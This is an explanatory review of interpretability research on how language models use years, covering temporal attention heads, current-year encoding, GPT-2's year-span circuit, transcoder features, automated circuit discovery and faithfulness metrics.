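In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that specialise in facts that change over time. They wrote prompts from Wikidata, such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was", and tested chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B, as well as Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters).

They began by looking for circuits. For each connection *e* between two components, they estimated how much its removal would lower the log-probability of the answer *o*<sub>T</sub> that was right in year *T*:

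$$S(e, T) = \log p(o_T \mid s, r, T) - \log p_{\text{without } e}(o_T \mid s, r, T)$$

Park and colleagues kept the connections that scored above 0.1. They did this for eight subjects, including David Beckham and Hewlett-Packard, in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit and the values of Roman numerals. In Llama 2, two heads (one in layer 15 and one in layer 18) appeared in almost every circuit for dated facts and in none of the circuits for unchanging facts. Qwen and Phi-3 had one such head each. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads.

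The circuits only partly reproduced the models' behaviour. Llama 2's circuits for dated facts averaged 55 on a scale where 100 means the circuit does at least as well as the whole model. By the scale's formula, a circuit with no preference for the right answer would still score about 37.

Switching off the temporal heads gives better evidence. The first two columns of results show the average probability of the right answer among the candidates, and the last shows the score on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

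| Model | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

These averages suggest a specific effect, but the size of the drop varies greatly between types of fact. In Phi-3, almost the whole drop comes from national defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average for the other six types fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. In Llama 2, about half of the drop comes from questions about the highest-grossing film of a year. Llama 2's probability for the right president fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%, so the model must have other ways of using the year.

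The comparison with unchanging facts is also limited because those prompts don't mention a year. A head that copies information from any year in the text would matter only for the dated prompts, whether or not the fact changes over time. A better control would be "In 2004, the capital of France was", which pairs a year with an unchanging fact. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers would also be a useful control.

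Park and colleagues tested whether the heads contribute only when the year is written as a number. In Llama 2, the heads also contributed, although less strongly, when the prompt identified the year by an event, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". They also tried to correct wrong answers by adding a head's value from other prompts at the position of the year. This changed Llama 2's answer for the president of Russia in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. The method worked most often with the layer 18 head in Llama 2 and with the temporal head in Qwen, but it had minimal effect in Phi-3.

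### Two routes from the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) traced how the year in a prompt affects the model's answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on TempLAMA facts, using prompts of the form "In [year], [subject] [relation]". Each query followed five completed examples of the same form, none of which shared the query's year, subject or relation.

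A pair of prompts was kept only if the prompts were identical except for the year, their correct answers differed, and the model got both right. This excludes cases in which a model names the same club for every year.

In the first experiment, Niwa and colleagues used attention knockout to block attention to the year in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the subject's tokens in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer. Blocking attention from the final position had little effect in the earliest layers but lowered the probability from the middle layers onwards. Blocking attention from the relation's tokens, such as "played", made much less difference. The year therefore seems to reach the answer by two routes, one through the subject's vector and one directly to the final position.

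#### The route through the subject

In the Ronaldo prompt, the year comes before the name, so the vector at the end of "Ronaldo" can already differ for 2010 and 2020.

To test whether this difference matters, Niwa and colleagues replaced the vector at the last subject token with the corresponding vector from the other prompt in the pair. In the Ronaldo example, they would run the 2020 prompt with the vector from 2010. In all four models, patching a middle layer raised the logit of the answer for the copied year and lowered the logit of the answer for the year in the prompt. The average logit of the subject's answers for other years hardly changed, so the patch doesn't just raise the logits of every club a player has belonged to.

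The vector might still contain nothing more specific than the year. "Ronaldo in 2010" could be the usual Ronaldo vector plus a vector for 2010 that is the same for everyone, and later layers could work out the club from the two. If so, it should be possible to turn the 2020 vector into the 2010 vector by adding a generic offset:

$$h_i(t) \approx h_i(t') + \tau(t, t')$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the vector for subject *i* in year *t*, and τ is the offset from year *t*′ to year *t*. Niwa and colleagues estimated τ by averaging the difference between the two years' vectors over other subjects. They then compared the offset with the true vector, while preventing every token in the query from reading the year so that information about it could not reach the answer by another route. The table gives the share of the logit difference between the two prompts that each recovered, at the layer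 where they differed most.

| Model | True vector | Generic offset | Offset as a share of the true vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.37 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.08 | 25% |
| Ministral | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0% |

Most of the effect therefore depends on the subject as well as the year. But the offset is an average over all kinds of subjects, so the control can't rule out an offset shared only by a narrower group, such as footballers.

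The relation then affects which heads read the subject's vector. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the last subject token changed most with the relation, relative to the year. Removing only what these heads copied from that token changed a correct answer in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for random heads with similar contributions.

For heads whose attention changed more with the year, it was only 2 to 5%. This suggests that the year mainly changes what the subject's vector contains and has less effect on which heads read it. The result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, who selected heads by their contribution to the answer and switched off their whole output.

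#### The direct route

Niwa and colleagues studied the direct route by isolating what attention copies from the year to the final position. They transferred the difference between the two years from one prompt to the other, which recovered 37 to 49% of the logit difference between the prompts. When they held the MLP outputs at the final position fixed, the same transfer recovered at most 1%.

The heads on this route therefore seem to carry information about the year to the final position, where MLPs use it to make one answer more likely. This adds to the three-stage account, in which attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the subject's vector.

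To compare the routes, the researchers let only the subject's tokens, only the final position, or both read the year. The separate gains from the two routes added up to almost exactly the gain from both together. The largest discrepancy was 7%, in DeepSeek. Together, the routes accounted for 69 to 90% of the year's effect in the unmodified models, so some information must pass through other tokens.

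The subject route contributed 64 to 75% of the combined gain for questions about the position a person held, but only 20 to 46% for questions about sports teams, so the direct route probably matters more in the Ronaldo example.

#### How far the result extends

The subject route exists only because the year comes before the subject. In "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2010, played for", the model processes the name before the year, so the name's vector can't depend on the year. Niwa and colleagues didn't test this order because they couldn't change the word order in English without making the sentence unusual. They also didn't test other languages or other ways of giving a date.

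The five examples may also make the model rely on the year more than it would without them, because each pairs a year with an answer that fits it. The results also don't show what goes wrong when a model names Ronaldo's 2020 club for 2010, because the researchers kept only correct pairs. The agreement between four models is weaker evidence than it seems, since the DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B.

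### The year a model assumes

The right answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" depends on the year, which the prompt doesn't mention. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tests whether models have a consistent notion of the present that could supply the year.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the current year in ten wordings, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged its answers. In the other, they gave the model "In [year] there" with many different years and compared the probability of the past forms "was" and "were" with that of the present and future forms "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely counts as the model's current year.

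In 13 models without instruction training, the tense test missed the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. The direct question was much less reliable at this stage. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the wordings. After fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, it answered 2023 for every wording, and the tense test gave about the same year. These results alone do not establish that both tests measure the same thing.

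The researchers then tried to change the model's current year in several ways. They stated a target year in the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. They fine-tuned the model on data with all the years shifted by a fixed amount. They also edited the weights, once to change the direct answer and once to change the tense. The table gives the results for two of the eight target years in OLMo2-1B.

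| Method | Target 1988: direct answer | Target 1988: tense test | Target 2041: direct answer | Target 2041: tense test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Weight edit for the direct answer | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit for tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

The first row comes from a version trained with a system prompt that stated the year. Across 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, this version gave the exact target year 94.6% of the time when asked directly, but only 1.7% in the tense test. Without that training, the system prompt changed the direct answer to the exact target year in about half the cases.

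Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the tense result close to some future targets but not to past ones. The tense test gave 2020 for all four targets before 2020, and 2022 for the target 2223. Each weight edit changed the result it was meant to change and left the other result close to its original value.

Results for other models are more mixed. When the system prompt stated the year, Qwen3.5-27B gave the exact target in 100% of direct answers and 53.3% of tense tests. Gemma3-4B did so in only 23.1% of direct answers but 39.9% of tense tests, so the direct answer isn't always easier to change.

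### Why the two tests disagree

A model can pass the tense test without comparing the year in the prompt with a current year. It could complete "In 1990 there" with "was" because "was" usually follows those words in its training data. To see what the data alone would predict, the researchers counted verb tenses after "In [year] there" in samples from OLMo2's two stages of pretraining. The counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, while OLMo2-1B gave 2021 and 2023. Telling the model that the current year is 1988 doesn't remove an association it learned from so much text.

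If the system prompt says "The current year is 1988", the model can answer a direct question about the year by copying it. A correct reply then doesn't show that the model will treat 1990 as the future.

Knockout experiments in OLMo2-7B also suggest that the computations differ. In the tense test, the early layers at the year's tokens and the late layers at the final token mattered most. For the direct question, the important tokens and layers changed with the wording. Often the first token mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. The researchers think this is because models tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. If so, these knockouts may have disrupted the model in general, and they are weaker evidence about how it answers the direct question.

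The researchers asked OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data 4% of the time and an earlier instance 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, they gave a current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time. A model that gives 2023 as the current year may therefore still name an earlier host city as the latest.

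One completion is poor evidence for a single internal variable such as "the current year". Even two completions may agree only because the model learned both from data that end around the same time. An intervention that moved both results by the same amount would be better evidence, but none of these methods did so across the range of target years.

A shared variable could still exist despite these failures. A weight edit might change only a later step that turns the variable into the year the model outputs, which would alter the direct answer but not the tense.

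The same caution applies to recall prompts. Suppose a patch changes the completion of "The American Civil War ended in the year" from 1865 to 1856. Before concluding that the patch changed the date the model uses for the war, a researcher should check whether the patched model also answers that the war was over by 1860.

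## How GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"

In a year-span prompt, the year only limits the answer, whereas in a prompt such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year selects a fact that the model has to recall. Hanna and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, completes year-span prompts. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Other researchers have since used the same prompt to test newer methods.

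### The prompts

The template is "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the last two digits of the start year. The 120 nouns come from FrameNet, a database of word meanings, and name things that can have a duration, such as "siege", "dynasty", "marriage" and "coma". The published list has "warfare" but not "war", the noun in the paper's example.

They left out years that GPT-2 reads as one token, such as 1700. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending. Start years therefore run from 02 to 98. (The paper gives the centuries as the 1100s to the 1700s when it describes the template, but its evaluation draws on 768 years between 1000 and 1899.)

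On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2's most likely ending was always later than the start year, and so were 98.6% of its top five. Probability jumped just after the start year and dropped 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages typically last in the training data. That is plausible, but they averaged over all the nouns, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-2 predicts longer durations for dynasties than for sieges. A general tendency to complete prompts with a year soon after the one already mentioned would produce a similar curve.

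### Two measures of success

Let *s* be the last two digits of the start year and *p*<sub>y</sub> the probability of the ending *y*. The two measures are

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$$

Both range from −1 to 1. The table applies them to two imaginary models that complete the prompt about 1732. All the probabilities are invented.

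| Next token | Model that uses the start year | Model that always favours 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Probability difference** | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 |
| **Cutoff sharpness** | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The second model has the higher probability difference because 99 is later than every start year in the experiment, but its cutoff sharpness of 0 shows that it doesn't use the start year.

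GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. Valid endings therefore received between 82% and 91% of the probability on average, depending on how much went to tokens that are not two-digit years. Its cutoff sharpness was 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. By comparison, a model that divided all its probability evenly among the 20 years after the start would score 5%.

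### Path patching

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching, to find the components responsible. Ordinary activation patching replaces an activation, which can change every later component that takes it as input. Path patching changes only what a component contributes along a chosen route.

The replacement values come from a second set of prompts in which the start year ends in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that raises the probability of endings after 32 on the original prompt will raise the probability of endings after 01 on this one, including 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original. Inserting its output into the original run should therefore lower the probability difference.

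Take MLP 10, in the second-to-last layer (the layers run from 0 to 11). The researcher can replace the MLP's direct contribution to the logits by subtracting one term from the last residual-stream vector and adding another:

$$x_N^{\text{patched}} = x_N^{\text{final}} - m_N^{10}(1732) + m_N^{10}(1701)$$

Here *m*<sub>N</sub><sup>10</sup> is the output of MLP 10 at the final position for the given start year. Layer 11 still receives the original output, so if the answer gets worse, the cause must be MLP 10's direct contribution and not a change in layer 11's computation.

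The same method works for longer routes. To find out what MLP 10 depends on, the researchers changed one earlier component's contribution to its input. They let the effect reach the logits directly and through MLP 11, but by no other route.

### The circuit

Hanna and colleagues used 490 prompts to work backwards from the logits. Of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 had the largest direct effects on the answer. The MLPs depend on attention to bring the start year to the final position. MLP 9 relies on the same layer 9 head, and MLP 8 relies on six heads in layers 5 to 8. These seven heads and four MLPs form the circuit.

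At the final position, the heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. Under the logit lens, their output favours those digits over every other token. When the start year is 1732, the heads evidently copy "32" to the final position, although 32 would be a wrong answer. The MLPs then shift the preference to later years. The table gives the pattern in each MLP's output and the drop in performance when the researchers patched its direct route to the logits or its routes through later MLPs.

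| MLP | Endings its output favours | Drop, direct route | Drop, routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Those close to the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Those after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Those after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after the start year | Not reported | None possible |

Hanna and colleagues interpret the pattern in MLP 11 as a limit on how long the event can last.

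To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they gave the original prompt to the circuit's connections and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original score (the rounded scores give 89.0%). Cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. They then extended the circuit back to the input tokens by adding MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. These components prepare the information at the start year's position that the later heads copy. The extended circuit's probability difference was 71.5%.

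To test necessity, they did the reverse, giving the 01 prompt to the circuit and the original prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model now gave wrong endings more probability than right ones. A negative score is expected if the circuit controls the answer, because the 01 prompt makes the circuit favour endings soon after 01, most of which are wrong for a start year such as 1732, rather than switching it off. The test shows that the rest of the model can't override the circuit, but not how well the model would do without it.

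Circuits of similar size elsewhere in the model did very badly if they included none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs, so an arbitrary set of eleven components would probably have failed the sufficiency test.

### How the MLPs could compare years

Hanna and colleagues examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 for an explanation of how it favours later years. Most of them hardly affected the answer. The contribution of neuron *j* to the logit of the ending *y* is

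$$c_j(s, y) = a_j(s)\,(w_j \cdot u_y)$$

where *a*<sub>j</sub>(*s*) is how active the neuron is for the start year *s*, *w*<sub>j</sub> is its fixed output vector and *u*<sub>y</sub> is the unembedding vector for *y*. A different start year can make the contribution larger or smaller, but the relative effect on the various endings stays the same. A single neuron therefore can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57.

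Several neurons together can favor endings later than the start year. For example, three neurons could have thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. Each is active if the last two digits of the start year are at or above its threshold, and it then lowers the logit of every ending up to that threshold by 1. For the start year 1745, the first two are active, so endings up to 20 lose 2, endings from 21 to 40 lose 1 and later ones lose nothing. Only the endings from 41 to 45 are wrongly left unchanged, and a fourth neuron with a threshold of 45 would lower them.

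One of the most important neurons favours later endings whatever the start year, and another lowers the scores of all endings when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century. But the ten most important neurons together produce a rough preference for later years, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

When the researchers reduced the input of MLP 8 to its first two principal components, the start years also lay in order along a curve. The output of one of the circuit's heads showed the same order, but the output of a head outside the circuit did not. The model's token vectors for two-digit numbers were already mostly in this order, although 02 to 09 formed a separate group.

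The experiments didn't confirm that the MLPs use this order to compare years. Removing the dimensions found by the principal component analysis changed performance little. The researchers also used LEACE, which removes all the information about a property that a linear function could extract. Applying it to the output of the attention heads only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

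The order of the years may still matter, since a drop of 17 points is not negligible and an MLP can use information that a linear function can't extract. But the heads also mark the start year as a particular token, so the MLPs could respond to "32" without using its place on a scale. In larger models, pushing activations along linear year directions changed the birth years the models gave, but those experiments involved recalled dates.

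### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts. The last column shows how much of the model's behaviour remained when they disabled everything outside the year-span circuit.

| Prompt | Suitable endings | Endings GPT-2 favours | Result with the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger than YY | Larger | 98.8% |
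| A price range in dollars, from 17YY to 17 | Larger | Larger | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger | Larger | 67.8% |
| "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Smaller | Larger | Over 90% |
| "lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Smaller | Larger | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Larger | YY itself | GPT-2 uses other components |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | Often one more than the last number | GPT-2 uses other components |

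Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the figure for the list in the third row to 90.3%. The model evidently uses the circuit for prices and plain lists as well as for periods of time.

GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. A war that ended in 1732 can't have started in 1750, but GPT-2 favours such answers. The BC prompt is less clear, because a war that began in 750 BC could in principle have ended in AD 780, although it would have lasted more than 1,500 years.

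A further test suggests that GPT-2 chooses a larger number almost by default. The researchers gave it lists of random years from one century, where any ending would be acceptable. After short lists, it mostly continued with a number larger than the last one. The share of smaller numbers grew with the length of the list and reached 50% at 20 numbers. The same circuit was responsible for this behavior.

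### Memorisation or arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is something between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The circuit does more than recall memorised sentences, because it works in several contexts and picks out the relevant number in each. But GPT-2 can't reliably name a smaller number or the exact next one, and there is no proof that it uses the order of the years. The MLPs might work as a lookup table that stores, for each start year, which endings are later.

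This argument combines two questions, the first of which is how the MLPs compare two numbers. There are fewer than a hundred start years and about a hundred endings, so a table of memorised comparisons and a general rule could give the same results for every pair. The model's success with prices doesn't show which it uses, since the same table would work just as well for prices. Pairs of numbers that the model never had the chance to compare in training would provide more useful evidence, but two-digit numbers are so common that such pairs would be hard to find.

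The second question is how GPT-2 determines that a prompt calls for a larger number. The misfires show that it does this crudely. They reveal little about how well it compares numbers, because even a perfect method of comparison gives the wrong answer when the model applies it to a prompt that calls for a smaller number.

Path patching with the 01 prompts was poorly suited to the second question. Both prompts contain the words "lasted from the year" and "to the year", so a component that detects a time span from these words would have almost the same output in both runs, and swapping the outputs would have almost no effect. The search could find the components that carry and compare the years, but would tend to miss those that trigger the comparison. Finding these would require pairs of prompts that share a start year but differ in whether GPT-2 continues with a larger number.

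### Sparse features for the same computation

The comparison is hard to describe in terms of neurons, because each does only a small part of it and many also respond to unrelated text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the neurons of MLP 10 with the sparse features of a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few features active at a time.

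They ran GPT-2 small on "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" with each two-digit number in place of YY. The MLP 10 features that varied most responded to early features for two-digit numbers through the same layer 9 head that Hanna and colleagues had found. Each of the three most variable features was active for a range of start years, raised the logits of the years after that range and lowered those of the years before it. These features resemble the imaginary neurons with thresholds described above.

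Dunefsky and colleagues then kept only the most variable features or neurons in MLP 10 and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24, features gave a better probability difference than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced the difference because that feature raised all endings about equally. Without it, a handful of features recovered most of the original performance, although even the full transcoder did not recover all of it.

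The comparison may be somewhat biased against neurons. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, while this study ranked them by how much their activity varied between prompts. A neuron's activity can vary a lot without affecting the answer much, so fewer neurons might have been enough with a better selection method.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all the MLPs at once. Each of its features can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. It selected the features with the most influence on the answer to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then measured what they contributed for other start years. Some of the features it picked out were:

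| Feature | Start years for which it contributes | Endings it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small numbers |
| 399423 | Odd ones | Even numbers |

The first feature barely depends on the start year, so it can raise the model's score for 62 even when the war began in 1790. The fourth works against the correct answer for many start years, although it ranked 14th of 137 in influence. In ordinary text, the last feature was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as at "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, including the contrast between odd and even.

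Features such as 349410 are weak evidence of memorisation, although Goodfire points out that they look like entries in a lookup table. Goodfire chose the features with a prompt about 1711, so unsurprisingly, some respond only to 11. A transcoder is also trained to keep few features active, so it may divide one smooth computation into many narrow features.

Goodfire also calculated what each feature would add to the logits by itself, and did not report switching any of them off. For several features, the calculated effect did not match the texts that activated them most. For example, feature 425104 was consistently active before the larger years in a passage, which suggests that it does depend on the other years in the text. Goodfire says the reason for these mismatches is unclear, and suggests that features may interact in ways the calculation leaves out.

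### When the ability appears in training

GPT-2 is available only as a fully trained model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) instead used the Pythia models, which have 154 saved versions from different points in training. They tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 200 year-span prompts and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

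The ability appeared soon after the models had processed about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. All the models above 160 million parameters learned it at roughly the same rate. Only the smallest model ended training with clearly worse results.

The ability appeared immediately after induction heads, which raise the probability of "B" after "A" if "A B" occurred earlier in the text. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", developed at about the same time. Tigges and colleagues think that how quickly such heads can form may limit how fast even large models learn the task. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because many other abilities could develop in the same early period.

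In GPT-2 small, the attention heads favour the start year itself, and the MLPs favour later years. Attention may contribute more to producing a later year in Pythia, because a successor head that turns 32 into 33 would already give a valid answer. However, Tigges and colleagues briefly checked the Pythia circuits for this task and describe them as similar to the known GPT-2 small circuit.

Successor behaviour in the circuits later declined, but performance did not. In the 160-million-parameter model, the main successor head lost this behaviour towards the end of training as another head showed more of it. A circuit diagram that names particular heads may therefore become outdated with further training. Tigges and colleagues found that the overall algorithm stays the same despite such changes, but they tested this only on a different task, in which the model must name the person who receives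 something.

Larger models also had larger circuits for the year-span task. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9, though this is based on only a handful of models. The researchers defined a circuit as the smallest set of components they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, so the larger circuits did not result simply from a stricter standard for larger models.

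### Automated searches and disputes over faithfulness

Path patching takes a lot of work, and researchers have developed several automated methods to find circuits without it. They often test these methods on the year-span task because they can compare the results with a circuit found by hand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs activations, on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. They used ten prompts at a time, half of them impossible to complete correctly, such as "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 19".

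The autoencoder assigned each head's output to one of up to 200 categories. If a head's output often fell into categories that occurred only with the valid prompts, the method included the head in the circuit. On the year-span task, its results agreed with Hanna and colleagues' circuit better than those of three earlier methods did. One of the three was ACDC, which cuts components or connections if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The new method took less than 15 seconds, while earlier ones took hours.

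But O'Neill and Bui looked only for attention heads, and in this task the MLPs do most of the comparison. A method could find all seven heads and still not show how GPT-2 favours later years. A high score also means only that the method's results match the published circuit. A method that found an important head missing from that circuit would score lower for it.

Automated methods often ignore position as well. If they include a connection in a circuit, they include it at every token, although the circuit here copies the start year from one particular token to another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, scored connections separately at each position. To avoid patching every connection, they estimated its effect on the probability difference *M* from the gradient:

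$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here the connection *e* leads from component *u* to component *v*, *z*<sub>u</sub> is the output of *u* for the original prompt and *z*<sub>u</sub>* is its output for the 01 prompt. The gradient measures how strongly *M* responds to small changes in the input of *v*. The estimate is linear, so it can be wrong where the model's response is strongly nonlinear. On the year-span task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than circuits without positions and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

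A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. The score depends on the definition used, and Haklay and colleagues distinguish two. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's probability difference divided by the full model's, which is how Hanna and colleagues got 89.5%. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model have the same most likely next token.

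Soft and hard faithfulness can differ widely on this task because many endings are valid. Suppose that after "1732" the full model most favours 40 and the circuit most favours 34, and that both give 85% of the probability to valid endings and 5% to invalid ones. Soft faithfulness is then 100% and hard faithfulness 0%. The soft measure is more relevant to how GPT-2 avoids impossible years, but a circuit that favours 1734 doesn't fully explain why the model chooses 1740. Haklay and colleagues prefer the hard measure because it is closer to what the model outputs.

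The faithfulness score also depends on which activations replace those outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested this on GPT-2's circuit for naming the person who receives something. Faithfulness was lower with activations from other prompts than with average activations, though the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers replaced whole components instead of connections. With average activations, the score also rose as the researchers averaged over more prompts. The paper argues that the original researchers might have found a different circuit if they had chosen a different method.

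That study did not test the year-span circuit, but the same choices affect the 89.5%. The 01 prompts make the test harder by pushing the rest of the model towards wrong answers, but they also make it easier by preserving everything they share with the original prompts, including the century and the wording. If averages over unrelated text had replaced the rest of the model, the circuit would have had to work without that shared information, and its score might well have been lower. Dunefsky and colleagues set the unused parts of MLP 10 to zero, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 89.5%.

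### Why Llama 3 scores zero

Haklay and colleagues also gave the year-span prompts to Llama-3-8B, a much larger and newer model. GPT-2 small completed 100% of them correctly, while Llama-3-8B completed 0.0% correctly.

Llama 3 responded with whitespace and gave the right endings a low probability, probably because its tokenizer splits a year such as 1732 into "173" and "2" rather than "17" and "32". Haklay and colleagues therefore left Llama 3 out of their circuit search for this task.

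The score doesn't show whether Llama 3 can tell that 1740 comes after 1732. A fairer prompt would end where the tokenizer divides the year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 173". The digits 3 to 9 would be valid and 0 to 2 invalid. This would test only short wars and the comparison of single digits, so the score would not be directly comparable with GPT-2's. To test longer wars, a researcher could end the prompt before the second year, let the model write the whole year and check whether it is later than 1732.

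## Interpretable features and unstated intermediate steps

Dunefsky and colleagues made GPT-2's comparison of years easier to describe by replacing neurons with sparse features. On recall prompts, the same approach can also reveal facts that the model retrieves on the way to its answer. For example, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should end in "Austin", and the obvious way to find that answer is to first identify the state as Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions.

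### How a sparse dictionary splits an activation

The vector at "War" in "The American Civil War ended in the year" is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. A sparse dictionary approximates it as a sum of a few directions taken from a much longer list. For an activation *x*, a sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

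The first step gives every feature a value. The function σ, typically ReLU, turns negative values into zero, so most features are inactive. The second step multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's fixed direction and adds the results. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few features. In a transcoder, *x* is the input of an MLP and the sum approximates the MLP's output.

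In an invented example, three features are active at "War": one for the American Civil War with a value of 8, one for wars in general with a value of 3, and one for the nineteenth century with a value of 2. The vector is then the sum of these features' directions in the dictionary, multiplied by 8, 3 and 2, plus an error. The researcher labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

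### From features to an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) links such features in an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. Each arrow represents the direct effect of one node on another.

To calculate these effects, the researchers build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this model keeps the attention patterns and normalisation values of the original run and adds a correction at each layer for whatever the features do not reproduce. With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by how well its output direction matches the second feature's input direction.

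A feature can also act through other features. If *A* is a table of all direct effects, *A*² covers the paths with two arrows, *A*³ those with three, and so on. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, add them all up to get the total indirect influence *B*:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Dallas features have a direct effect of 0.6 on the Texas features and 0.2 on "Austin", and that the Texas features have an effect of 0.5 on "Austin". The path through Texas contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Adding the direct effect of 0.2 gives Dallas a total influence of 0.5 on the answer, of which 60% goes through Texas.

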